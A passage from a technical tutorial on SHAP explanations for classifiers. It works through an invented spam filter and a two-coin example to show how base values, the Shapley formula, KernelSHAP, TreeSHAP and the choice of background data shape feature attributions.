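# Reading SHAP Summary Plots and Mean Absolute SHAP Values for a Classifier, and What Near-Zero Values Mean

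## The classifier, its output and the base value

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a machine-learning model's output one case at a time, where a case might be an email, a patient or a loan application. It divides the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output among the inputs. Each input's share is its SHAP value, which can be positive, negative or zero. Lundberg and Lee (2017) named the method and gave it its present form in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

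Most people first see SHAP values in two plots that summarise them over many cases. The bar plot ranks the inputs by the average size of their SHAP values. The beeswarm plot draws a dot for every case and uses colour to show the direction of each effect. Often a few inputs dominate both plots and many others sit close to zero. Whether those others are useless depends on what the SHAP values add up to, and so on what the model outputs.

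### A small spam filter

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes. It takes inputs called features, such as the length of a message or the age of a patient, and usually outputs a number for each case before assigning a label. With two classes, a higher number means the features point more strongly to the class of interest, such as spam for a spam filter.

The following filter is an invention, simple enough that anyone can check its SHAP values by hand. It has four features:

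- *unknown* is 1 if the sender is not in the address book and 0 otherwise. Half of all messages have a 1.
- *link* is 1 if the message contains a link. Again, half of them do.
- *executable* is 1 if the message carries a program file as an attachment, which happens in 1% of messages.
- *z* is the length of the message, rescaled so that the shortest message has −1 and the longest has 1, with every length in between equally common.

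The features are independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others. Real mail is unlikely to be so tidy (strangers probably send more links than friends do), but independence keeps the arithmetic short. The filter's output is

$$f = -3.13 + 2\cdot\text{unknown} + 0.2\cdot\text{link} + 3\cdot\text{executable} + (3z^2 - 1)$$

Only the last term is nonlinear. It equals −1 for a message of medium length and rises to 2 at both ends of the scale, so it raises the spam score of very short and very long messages.

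### Log-odds and probability

The number *f* is not a probability. It can be negative, and it can exceed 1. It is a log-odds: if *p* is the predicted probability of spam, the odds are *p*/(1−*p*), and the log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds. Going back the other way,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}$$

A log-odds of 0 is a probability of 0.5. Negative values correspond to lower probabilities and positive values to higher ones, but *p* never reaches 0 or 1, however far *f* moves in either direction. Log-odds suit a model that adds up evidence because they have no upper or lower limit, so each feature can add its amount whatever the others have already added.

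Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds. An unknown sender adds 2, which multiplies the odds of spam by about 7.4. An executable attachment multiplies them by about 20, and a link by only 1.2. What these steps do to the probability depends on where the message started, as four messages with no link and no attachment illustrate:

| Sender | Length | Log-odds | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|---|
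| known | medium (z = 0) | −4.13 | 0.02 |
| unknown | medium (z = 0) | −2.13 | 0.11 |
| known | longest (z = 1) | −1.13 | 0.24 |
| unknown | longest (z = 1) | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The unknown sender adds exactly 2 to the log-odds in both pairs, which raises the probability by 9 percentage points for the medium message and 46 for the long one.

Classifiers differ in the scale of their output. According to the SHAP library's documentation, XGBoost and LightGBM, which add up the results of many small decision trees, output log-odds by default, while the random forests in the Python library scikit-learn output probabilities. SHAP values have the same unit as the output they explain, so a reader of a plot needs to know which unit that is.

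### From a probability to a class

A spam filter labels a message "spam" when its predicted probability of being spam is above a threshold that somebody has to choose. Scikit-learn's guide *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* distinguishes the statistical problem of estimating a probability from the decision about how to act on it, using the example of estimating the chance of rain and deciding whether to take an umbrella. Scikit-learn's default threshold is 0.5 for probabilities and 0 for models that output scores.

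The default threshold of 0.5 is often a poor choice, because the two possible mistakes are rarely equally harmful. A doctor looking for tumours would rather order some needless tests than miss a cancer, and so wants a threshold well below 0.5. In scikit-learn's insurance example, the best threshold for the business was about 0.02. A spam filter needs a higher threshold, since losing a genuine message is usually worse than having to delete an unwanted one.

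At a threshold of 0.5, the small filter labels about 9.5% of messages as spam. Raising the threshold to 0.9, a log-odds of about 2.2, reduces the share to below 0.2%. At that threshold, no message without an executable attachment can go to the spam folder, because the highest log-odds such a message can reach is 1.07, a probability of 0.74.

Changing the classification threshold does not change *f*, so each message keeps the same log-odds and the same SHAP values. Messages with predicted probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 get opposite labels at the default threshold, although their log-odds, which SHAP explains, are almost the same.

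### Confidence, correctness and calibration

Confidence is the probability that the classifier assigns to the class it predicts. At the default threshold, a message with a spam probability of 0.98 gets the label "spam" with confidence 0.98, and a message with a spam probability of 0.02 gets the label "not spam", also with confidence 0.98.

A label is correct if it matches the truth. If a new colleague sends a long message with a link and a program attached, the message will score 0.98 on this filter, and the label will be wrong. One such mistake is consistent with the score, because 0.98 allows for two genuine messages in every hundred.

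Whether there really are about two in a hundred depends on the classifier's calibration, the agreement between its predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) defines a two-class classifier as calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the cases to which it assigns 0.8 belong to the positive class. Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together, so it can't be judged from a single message.

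Classifiers are often poorly calibrated, and in different directions. In a comparison in scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class, pushed its probabilities towards 0 and 1. Random forests rarely gave probabilities near either end. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features on the log-odds scale much as the spam filter does, was well calibrated, though the data came from a process of exactly the form it assumes.

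Classifiers also differ in how much their probabilities need correcting. Berta and colleagues ran nearly 2,000 experiments on dozens of methods that adjust a trained classifier's probabilities. Most methods consistently improved the probabilities of image classifiers, but none did so for older types of classifier on two-class tabular data.

Good calibration does not make a classifier useful. A spam filter that gave every message the same probability, equal to the overall share of spam, would be calibrated but could not tell spam from other messages. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) included a predictor of this kind among 21 classifiers, and it had the best average rank on one measure of calibration error.

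Their results also show that calibration can improve with almost no change in accuracy. The most effective of the five adjustment methods they tried cut log-loss, a penalty that grows as the probability given to the true class shrinks, by about 14% on average. The largest average gain in accuracy from any method was about 0.008%. This is expected because an adjusted probability changes the label only if it crosses the threshold, and most do not. Each adjustment used data that would otherwise have gone into training the classifier, so the 14% reflects both the adjustment and the smaller training set. Strong models such as CatBoost (another tree-based program) seldom gained anything.

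SHAP is applied after the classifier has produced its output. It divides up that output whether or not the label was correct and whether or not the probability was calibrated.

### The base value

To say how much the unknown sender contributed to a message's log-odds of 0.87, we first have to choose a base value, which is what the output would have been with no information about the message. SHAP uses the average output. Lundberg and Lee describe the base value as what the model would predict "if we did not know any features".

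The base value is an average over a set of cases called the background data. This may be the whole training set, as in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2026), or a sample from it. For tree-based models, the SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random cases. It also offers an option that needs no separate background set and instead uses the counts of training cases that the trees recorded during training. Changing the background data can change both the base value and the SHAP values.

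For the spam filter the background is all mail, with the frequencies listed above. Because the features simply add, the average output is the sum of the average terms. Half of messages have an unknown sender, which contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1. Links contribute 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and executables 3 × 0.01 = 0.03. The average of *z*² over a uniform range from −1 to 1 is 1/3, so the length term averages 3 × 1/3 − 1 = 0. Altogether:

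$$-3.13 + 1 + 0.1 + 0.03 + 0 = -2.0$$

The base value is −2.0, which converts to a probability of 0.12.

The average predicted probability of spam is about 0.18, higher than the 0.12 obtained by converting the base value. The base value is an average of log-odds, and converting that average to a probability gives a different result from averaging the probabilities themselves. For example, two messages with log-odds of −6 and 0 have average log-odds of −3, which converts to a probability of 0.05. Their individual probabilities are 0.002 and 0.5, which average 0.25. The results differ because the conversion turns all log-odds below about −3 into probabilities between 0 and about 0.05, so a very low log-odds can lower the average log-odds a lot while hardly changing the average probability.

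In *Shap explanation of XGBoost Classifier*, a question on the XGBoost forum, a user had checked that the base value plus the SHAP values gave the right log-odds for every case, but could not see why the base value, converted to a probability, did not match the share of positive cases in the training data. The software was correct, because the base value was an average of log-odds, which need not equal that share when converted to a probability. With a model that outputs probabilities, such as a scikit-learn random forest, the base value is already an average probability, so this mismatch does not arise.

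With the base value in place, the central property of SHAP fits on one line:

$$\text{base value} + \text{sum of the SHAP values} = \text{output}$$

The SHAP documentation gives a simple example, a decision tree with one split. The tree uses a single feature, which is 1 in half of the training cases and 0 in the rest, and its output equals the feature's value. The base value is 0.5, so the feature's SHAP value is 0.5 for a case with output 1 and −0.5 for a case with output 0.

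Lin and Fukuyama give the more realistic case of a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one person the log-odds was −6.75, a probability of roughly 1 in 850, and having no capital gains accounted for the largest part of the difference from the average. In the spam filter, the long message from an unknown sender has an output of 0.87, which is 2.87 above the base value, so its four SHAP values must add up to 2.87.

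### Where the method came from

Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule for splitting that 2.87 in 1953, as a way to evaluate a player's prospects in a game with several players (Hart, 2008, *Shapley Value*). The players can earn more together than apart, and the Shapley value gives each of them a share of the gain, found by averaging what the player adds on joining the others. To explain a model, one treats the features as the players and the output as the gain.

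Before SHAP, Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin applied Shapley's idea to regression in 2001, but their method required training a new model for every subset of the features. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko later used the idea to explain individual predictions without retraining. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), Lundberg and Lee built on Štrumbelj and Kononenko's work and drew each prediction as a row of red and blue bars pushing the output right or left from the base value. Their 2017 paper introduced the name SHAP and grouped six existing explanation methods into a single family.

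Computing time was still an obstacle to explaining whole data sets. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Explainable AI for Trees* that general-purpose sampling would have needed almost two days of processor time for the basic explanations of a set of chronic kidney disease records. Their algorithm for tree-based models computes the values exactly and is several orders of magnitude faster on models of moderate size. This made it practical to explain every case in a data set and combine the results into a picture of the whole model.

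## How a SHAP value is computed

In the spam filter, each feature adds its own term regardless of the others' values, so it is easy to guess a fair split of the 2.87 for the long message from an unknown sender. In most classifiers, the effect of one feature depends on the values of others. A program attachment might raise the score a lot when it comes from a stranger and hardly at all when it comes from a colleague, and then it is unclear how much of the score comes from the attachment and how much from the sender.

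The Shapley method starts with all features unknown and reveals them one at a time, crediting each with the resulting change in the model's expected output. That change usually depends on which features were revealed earlier, so a feature's Shapley value is the average of its changes over every possible order.

### The value function

Write *D* for the set of features, *d* for their number and *x* for the case to explain. A coalition *S* is a subset of *D*, the features we treat as known for the moment. The value function *v* gives the model's expected output for each coalition:

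$$v(S) = E\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right]$$

Here $x_S$ is the set of known features, with their values from *x*. $X_{\bar S}$ is the set of all other features, with values drawn at random from the background data, and *E* is the average over those draws. With 100 background cases, one copies them all, replaces the features in *S* with their values from *x*, runs the model on each copy and averages the 100 outputs.

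This is interventional SHAP. Conditional SHAP instead fills in the unknown features with values that tend to occur with the known ones. The two methods give the same values when the features are independent, as they are in the spam filter.

The empty and full coalitions need no new calculation. When no feature values are known, *v*(∅) is the base value. When all of them are known, there is nothing to fill in, so *v*(*D*) is the model's output for the case.

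### The Shapley formula

When feature *i* joins a coalition *S*, the expected output changes by *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*), the feature's marginal contribution to *S*. A feature has one marginal contribution for every coalition it could join. Its SHAP value, written φ with the feature's index, is a weighted average of them all:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

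The sum runs over every coalition that does not contain *i*, including the empty one. |*S*| is the number of features in the coalition, and the exclamation mark denotes a factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24.

The fraction in front looks arbitrary until one counts orders. Line up all *d* features at random. There are *d*! possible orders. In how many of them do exactly the members of *S* come before feature *i*? The members of *S* can stand in |*S*|! different orders, then comes *i*, and the remaining *d* − |*S*| − 1 features can follow in (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! orders. Multiplying the two and dividing by *d*! gives the fraction, which is therefore the probability that *i* finds precisely the coalition *S* already known when its turn comes. The formula is the same thing as

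$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!} \sum_{\pi} \left[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

where π runs over all orders and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before *i* in the order π.

In the spam filter, *d* = 4, so the link can join eight coalitions of the other three features. The empty coalition and the full trio each have weight 1/4, and each single feature and each pair has weight 1/12. Each coalition size has a total weight of 1/4, because a feature is equally likely to be first, second, third or last in a random ordering.

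The formula above weights coalitions correctly, but the one printed in Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper gives wrong values if programmed as written. It uses the same weight expression in a sum over coalitions that already include the feature, which shifts every weight by one coalition size. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025) gives a small example in which the values from the printed formula sum to 1, although the output is 2 above the base value.

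### Two coins by hand

Take a classifier with two features, each the result of a fair coin toss, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The tosses are independent, and the log-odds are

| | coin 2 = 0 | coin 2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| coin 1 = 0 | 3 | 0 |
| coin 1 = 1 | 0 | 1 |

All four outcomes are equally likely, so the base value is (3 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1.

Take the row in which both coins show 1, written (1,1). Its output is 1. Two features make four coalitions:

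| Known | Outputs still possible | *v* |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3, 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| coin 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| coin 2 | 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| both coins | 1 | 1 |

The coins can become known in two orders. If coin 1 comes first, it lowers the expected output from 1 to 0.5, a contribution of −0.5, and coin 2 then raises it back to 1, a contribution of +0.5. If coin 2 comes first, the contributions are swapped. Each coin's SHAP value is the average of its two contributions, (−0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0. The initial expected output and the two SHAP values add up to the model's output, 1 + 0 + 0 = 1.

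The row (0,0) has output 3. If we know only that one of the coins shows 0, the possible outputs are 3 and 0, which average 1.5. The coin that goes first therefore contributes +0.5 and the other +1.5. Each coin goes first in one of the two orders, so each has a SHAP value of 1, the average of 0.5 and 1.5.

In the row (1,0), the model's output is 0. Knowing only coin 1 lowers the expected output from 1 to 0.5, and knowing only coin 2 raises it to 1.5. If coin 1 is revealed first, each coin contributes −0.5. If coin 2 is revealed first, coin 2 contributes +0.5 and coin 1 contributes −1.5. Averaging over the two orders gives SHAP values of −1 for coin 1 and 0 for coin 2. In the row (0,1), coin 1 gets 0 and coin 2 gets −1.

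| Row | Output | SHAP value of coin 1 | SHAP value of coin 2 | Base value plus SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| (1,0) | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 |

Using both orders avoids problems with an older, unpublished method for explaining decision trees, which Lundberg and colleagues call Saabas values. That method uses only the order in which the tree splits on the features. For the row (1,1), it would give −0.5 to whichever coin the tree split on first and +0.5 to the other. Lundberg and colleagues found that it systematically gives too little credit to features near the top of a tree. It can even lower a feature's credit when the model changes to depend on that feature more.

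### The shortcut for additive models

Some models are a constant plus one separate term per feature, *f*(*x*) = *c* + *g*₁(*x*₁) + … + *g*_d(*x*_d), where each *g* can be any function of its own feature. For such a model with independent features, the value function is

$$v(S) = c + \sum_{j \in S} g_j(x_j) + \sum_{j \notin S} E[g_j(X_j)]$$

Known features contribute their actual terms and unknown ones their average terms. When feature *i* joins a coalition, its own term switches from the average to the actual value and nothing else moves. The marginal contribution is the same for every coalition, so averaging over coalitions leaves it as it is:

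$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - E[g_i(X_i)]$$

In an additive model, each SHAP value is the feature's term minus the average of that term. Interventional SHAP gives this result even when features are dependent, but conditional SHAP requires the features to be independent. In a linear model, each term is a weight times a feature, so the SHAP value is the weight times the feature's distance from its mean. Lundberg and Lee give the same formula, but they list the model's constant as the base value, which is correct only if the averages of the terms add up to zero.

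The spam filter has exactly this additive form:

| Feature | Term | Average of the term | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *unknown* | 2 · *unknown* | 1 | +1 for an unknown sender, −1 for a known one |
| *link* | 0.2 · *link* | 0.1 | +0.1 with a link, −0.1 without |
| *executable* | 3 · *executable* | 0.03 | +2.97 with a program attached, −0.03 without |
| length | 3*z*² − 1 | 0 | 3*z*² − 1, between −1 and +2 |

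For the long message from an unknown sender, with no link or attachment, the SHAP values sum to 1 − 0.1 − 0.03 + 2 = 2.87, as they should. For the new colleague's long message with a link and a program, they sum to 1 + 0.1 + 2.97 + 2 = 6.07, which raises the log-odds from −2.0 to 4.07, a probability of 0.98. For a medium-length message from a known sender, with no link or attachment, they sum to −1 − 0.1 − 0.03 − 1 = −2.13, which lowers the log-odds to −4.13.

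A feature whose value is 0 can still have a nonzero SHAP value. The absence of a link contributes −0.1 because half of all messages have one. The absence of a program contributes only −0.03 because nearly all messages lack one and the average already reflects that.

### The axioms and the uniqueness theorem

One could split the gap between output and base value in many other ways. The usual defence of Shapley's is that no other rule meets four conditions at once. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of explanation methods, state them in terms of the value function:

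- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the whole gap, *v*(*D*) − *v*(∅).
- *Symmetry*: if two features make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them, they get equal shares.
- *Linearity*: if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, each feature's share is the same weighted sum of its shares in those two. The SHAP values of a forest of trees are thus the sums, or averages, of the values for the single trees.
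- *Null player*: a feature whose marginal contribution to every coalition is 0 gets 0.

Shapley proved in 1953 that exactly one rule satisfies all four for every value function. The two coins can be used to follow the proof. For the row (1,1), the value relative to the base value is −0.5 when only coin 1 is known, −0.5 when only coin 2 is known, and 0 when both are known. These values are the sum of three simple games. The first has the value −0.5 whenever coin 1 is known, the second has the value −0.5 whenever coin 2 is known, and the third has the value +1 when both are known. Each is 0 otherwise.

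In the game that depends only on coin 1, coin 2 is a null player and gets 0, so by efficiency coin 1 gets the whole −0.5. The coins are interchangeable in the game that needs both, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets half of the +1. By linearity the shares add up, which gives each coin −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. Any value function, with any number of features, splits into such games in exactly one way, and the axioms fix the shares in each game, so they always lead to a single answer.

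Lundberg and Lee derived the same values from a different set of conditions. Local accuracy is the same as efficiency, and missingness gives a value of 0 to features that are absent from the case. Under consistency, if a model changes so that a feature's marginal contributions all rise or stay the same, its SHAP value does not fall. They argued that symmetry follows from consistency and so doesn't need to be a separate condition.

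Symmetry has to be among the axioms, as van Batenburg shows with a counterexample. A rule can use one fixed order of the features for every case and credit each feature with its marginal contribution in that order. This rule meets all three of Lundberg and Lee's conditions. But if two interchangeable features are worth 1 each on their own and 3 together, the rule gives 1 to whichever comes first and 2 to the other. Van Batenburg proves a repaired version of the theorem that includes symmetry.

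### What uniqueness leaves unsettled

The theorem takes the value function as given, so someone still has to choose it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that this choice makes the uniqueness result meaningless in practice, since different value functions give very different SHAP values for the same model and case. "Meaningless" seems too strong, because the axioms do determine a unique split once the value function is chosen. But they hold for the value function and not necessarily for the model. A feature the model never reads is always a null player in interventional SHAP, so its value is zero, whereas in conditional SHAP it may get credit through features it is associated with.

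SHAP values also depend on what we count as a feature. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens in conditional SHAP when the data contain the same feature twice. Its argument also applies to the coins. Suppose we add a third feature that always equals coin 2 and explain the row (1,1) again. The copy gives the same information as coin 2. Coin 1 comes first in a third of the orders, where it contributes −0.5. In the other two-thirds, it comes after coin 2 or its copy and contributes +0.5. Its SHAP value is therefore −1/6 + 1/3 = 1/6, while coin 2 and its copy get −1/12 each.

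Without the copy, both coins had a share of 0. The log-odds of every possible case are unchanged, and the shares still add up to the gap, but the gap is divided differently.

The axioms are a choice, and the Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory, doesn't satisfy all of them. It gives every coalition equal weight instead of using random orders. For the coins with the copy, it assigns 1/4 to coin 1 and 0 to the other two features. These values add up to 1/4, but the gap is 0, so the rule breaks efficiency. This is a serious defect if the explanation has to add up to the model's output, but it may not matter much to somebody who only wants to rank the features.

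### Why exact computation grows as 2^*d*

To apply the formula to one feature, we need the value of every coalition without that feature and of the same coalition with it. Together these are all 2^*d* subsets of *D*, since each feature is either in a subset or out of it. The same coalition values can be used for every other feature. Each one is an average over the background data, so with 100 background cases it takes 100 runs of the model. The coalition values must be recomputed for each explained case, because the known features take their values from that case.

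The spam filter's four features form 16 coalitions, while 20 features form 1,048,576. With 100 background cases, explaining one prediction from a 20-feature model takes about 105 million model runs. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features. The kidney data in Lundberg and colleagues' work have 333 features, and the number of coalitions has 101 digits. Going through every order of the features would take even more computation, since 20 features have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders.

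Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, note that computing SHAP values exactly is NP-hard in general, so a fast exact method for every kind of model is very unlikely. They divide the practical methods into two families. Some work for any model and estimate the values from a sample of coalitions, and KernelSHAP is the best known of these. Others use the structure of one type of model, as the additive shortcut does for additive models and TreeSHAP does for decision trees.

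### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP turns the problem into a regression. Each coalition becomes one data point. Its inputs are *d* zeros and ones, 1 for a known feature and 0 for an unknown one, and its target is *v*(*S*). The method then fits an additive formula,

$$u(S) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$$

by least squares, with this weight for each coalition:

$$W(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

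The bracket in the denominator is the number of coalitions of that size. With four features, coalitions of one or three features have weight 1/4 and pairs have weight 1/8. The denominator is 0 for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite. In practice, this means that φ₀ must exactly equal the base value, and the other coefficients must add up to exactly the output minus the base value.

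If the regression includes every coalition, its coefficients are exactly the SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee proved this, and it holds in the coin example. For the row (1,1), only two coalitions remain after the constraints, coin 1 alone and coin 2 alone, and both have a value 0.5 below the base. A perfect fit would need both coefficients to be −0.5, but they must add up to 0, so the closest fit sets both to 0. The fitted formula misses both coalitions by 0.5, but its coefficients are still the exact SHAP values because the formula only has to fit as closely as possible.

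Using a sample of coalitions instead of all 2^*d* reduces the computation. The number of model runs is then the number of sampled coalitions times the number of background cases, and the regression takes little time by comparison. Sampling introduces random error, so two computations for the same prediction can give different values.

For an unbiased variant of KernelSHAP, *Adalina* (2026) derives an upper limit on the number of coalition values needed to keep the total error below ε with a chosen probability. For *d* features, the limit grows as *d* log *d*/ε², much more slowly than the 2^*d* coalitions needed for an exact computation. Doubling the number of features a little more than doubles the limit, while halving the error quadruples it. The way coalitions are sampled may also matter. *PolySHAP* (2026) recommends making every coalition size equally likely, on the grounds that this gives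 better estimates than sampling in proportion to the kernel weights. The limits in *Adalina* grow at the same rate under both schemes, so any gain there is a constant factor.

Chen and colleagues measured the error of sampling methods on XGBoost models with 100 trees, for which exact values are available, using data sets with 10, 79 and 280 features. KernelSHAP with paired sampling, which pairs each sampled coalition with the coalition of all the other features, converged to the exact values fastest on the two smaller sets. On the largest, methods that spend more samples on the features whose contributions vary most did better. To find out why, the researchers added 100 features that had no effect on the model to the smallest data set. The sampling methods converged more slowly, but those that could shift samples to other features slowed least.

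KernelSHAP can give a feature with a true value of 0 an estimate slightly above or below 0. If this random error is as large as the differences between minor features, their order in the ranking is due to chance. Some versions add a lasso penalty to the regression to reduce the noise. This penalty sets small coefficients to exactly 0, so a zero may come from the penalty rather than the model. Chen and colleagues point out that regularised versions reduce variance but introduce some bias.

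Adding up the SHAP values and comparing the total with the output does not catch any of these errors, because KernelSHAP constrains the total to be correct however few coalitions it samples. Repeating the run with a different random seed is a better test.

The coalition values are a second source of error because they come from a finite background sample. Limits like those in *Adalina* take these values as given. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) knew of no result that bounded how far KernelSHAP's estimates could be from the true SHAP values when everything is computed from a finite sample.

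### TreeSHAP

Decision trees allow an exact calculation of SHAP values. The first step is to compute *v*(*S*) quickly, without a background data set, using a method that Lundberg and colleagues describe as a walk down the tree. At a split on a known feature, the method follows the branch that the case belongs to. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each by the number of training cases that went that way.

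Suppose a tree for the coins splits on coin 1 and then on coin 2, with the training cases spread evenly over its four leaves. For the row (1,1) with only coin 2 known, the walk follows both branches of the first split and then the coin 2 = 1 branch on each side. It reaches leaves with outputs 0 and 1, which average 0.5, as before.

Repeating the walk for every coalition would again take 2^*d* walks. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), the first paper on TreeSHAP, presents this slow version and then a faster one. The faster version works because whether a case reaches a given leaf depends only on the features on the path to that leaf, a handful even in a model with hundreds. Every other feature is a null player for that leaf. By linearity, one can compute the SHAP values for each leaf separately and add them up.

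For the row (1,1), the leaf with output 1 contributes 0.25 when neither coin is known, 0.5 when one is known and 1 when both are known, which gives each coin +0.375. The leaf with output 3, for the case (0,0), contributes 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 when neither coin is known and 0 once either is known, because a coin showing 1 rules out (0,0). This gives each coin −0.375. The other two leaves have output 0 and contribute nothing, so each coin's SHAP value is again 0.375 − 0.375 = 0.

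The full algorithm does this for all leaves in one descent:

1. On the way down, it keeps a running record of what share of all coalitions would reach the current node. It keeps a separate share for each coalition size, since the Shapley weights depend on size.
2. At each split, an operation called EXTEND adds the new feature to this record, once as known and once as unknown.
3. If the path splits on the same feature again, a reverse operation called UNWIND first takes out the earlier entry.
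4. At a leaf, UNWIND removes each feature on the path in turn. What remains gives the weight of that feature's marginal contributions there, and the algorithm multiplies it by the leaf's output and adds the result to the feature's SHAP value.

The running time grows as *TLD*², where *T* is the number of trees, *L* is the largest number of leaves in a tree and *D* now stands for the greatest depth. For 1,000 trees of depth 6 with 64 leaves each, that is about 2.3 million steps. The slow version's running time grows as *TLd*2^*d*, which is about 1.3 trillion steps for 20 features. These figures are only orders of magnitude, but the gap widens with each added feature because *TLD*² does not depend on the number of features. The result also has no random error, so a second run gives the same values.

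Newer algorithms are faster still. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) describes one that does a large calculation once for the whole model. The time to explain each case then grows in proportion to tree depth rather than its square.

TreeSHAP's values are exact for a particular value function. As the algorithm moves down the tree, it estimates the unknown features from the training cases recorded along the path. Chen and colleagues therefore class this path-dependent TreeSHAP as a biased estimate of conditional SHAP, though one without random variation. It is the most widely used form, according to *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026), even though it can explain equivalent trees differently.

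If the two coins are correlated, so that (0,0) and (1,1) each make up 40% of the training cases and the two mixed rows 10% each, the base value becomes 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The row (1,1) still has output 1. For a tree that splits on coin 1 first, the walk gives 0.8 when only coin 1 is known and 0.5 when only coin 2 is known, so the SHAP values are −0.15 for coin 1 and −0.45 for coin 2. A tree that splits on coin 2 first gives the same outputs as the first tree, but the two SHAP values are swapped. Interventional SHAP and exact conditional SHAP both give −0.3 to each coin for either tree.

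The interventional version of TreeSHAP avoids this dependence on the tree's layout. It compares the case with each of *R* background cases and averages the results. The average is exact for those background cases, but the running time grows as *TRL*, so the factor *R* can make it slow. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* reports that the SHAP package limits this version to 100 background cases, the bottom of the range that SHAP's documentation recommends.

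Even an exact algorithm is subject to rounding errors, which can build up with very deep trees. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) checks for this by measuring the difference between the model's output and the base value plus the SHAP values, and counts a difference above 10⁻⁴ as a failure. In its tests on text classifiers with trees up to 100 levels deep, Linear TreeSHAP took between a twentieth and a quarter of the time of the original algorithm, but *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* reports that Linear TreeSHAP is numerically unstable. Comparing the sum with the model's output is an informative check here because TreeSHAP does not force the two to match. The check does not detect the dependence on the tree's layout, though, because the SHAP values for both trees for the correlated coins add up to −0.6, the difference between the output of 1 and the base value of 1.6.

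## How background data, output scale and feature encoding change the values

Computing SHAP values requires choosing the background cases, a rule for filling in unknown features, the output to explain and the form in which the features enter the calculation. The software uses its defaults for any choice the user doesn't make. Any of these choices can change the SHAP values even when the classifier stays the same.

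### Background data

The long message from an unknown sender, with no link and no program attached, has a SHAP value of +1 for *unknown* when the background is all mail. If an analyst who studies only mail from strangers uses that mail as the background, the sender's term is 2 in every background message. Its average rises from 1 to 2, so *unknown* gets 2 − 2 = 0 for this message and for every other message from an unknown sender.

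| Background | Base value | *unknown* | *link* | *executable* | length | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all mail | −2.0 | +1 | −0.1 | −0.03 | +2 | 0.87 |
| unknown senders only | −1.0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.03 | +2 | 0.87 |
| known senders only | −3.0 | +2 | −0.1 | −0.03 | +2 | 0.87 |

The filter still adds 2 to the log-odds of each message from a stranger. With the strangers-only background, every message in the comparison has that 2, so it is part of the base value. The +1 helps explain why this message scores higher than mail in general. The 0 is correct for explaining why it scores higher than other strangers' mail, but it doesn't mean that the filter ignores the sender.

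Only the sender's value changes here because the filter adds up separate terms. When features interact, restricting the background for one feature can change the value of another. For the two coins and the row (1,1), both SHAP values were 0 when the background contained all four outcomes. If the background contains only rows where coin 2 shows 1, the possible outputs are 0 and 1, so the base value is 0.5. Coin 1 then gets +0.5, and coin 2 still gets 0.

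*VARSHAP* (2025), which proposes a rival method, makes a similar comparison. It explains one fixed point, where both features are 0, using two data sets that differ in a distant region. Both features had positive SHAP values with the first data set, but with the second, the first feature's value rose and the other feature's became negative. The pattern was almost the same for trained neural networks and for the true functions, so training error does not explain it. *VARSHAP* treats this as a flaw in SHAP, and it is one for a reader who wants a description of the model near the point. But SHAP values divide up the difference between the model's output at that point and its average output over the background data, and that average had changed.

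*RelShap* (2026) reports that choosing the background from the training data or the full data makes a negligible difference if the two have similar distributions, but that a heavily skewed or deliberately manipulated background can distort the values substantially. The strangers-only background is an extreme case of skew.

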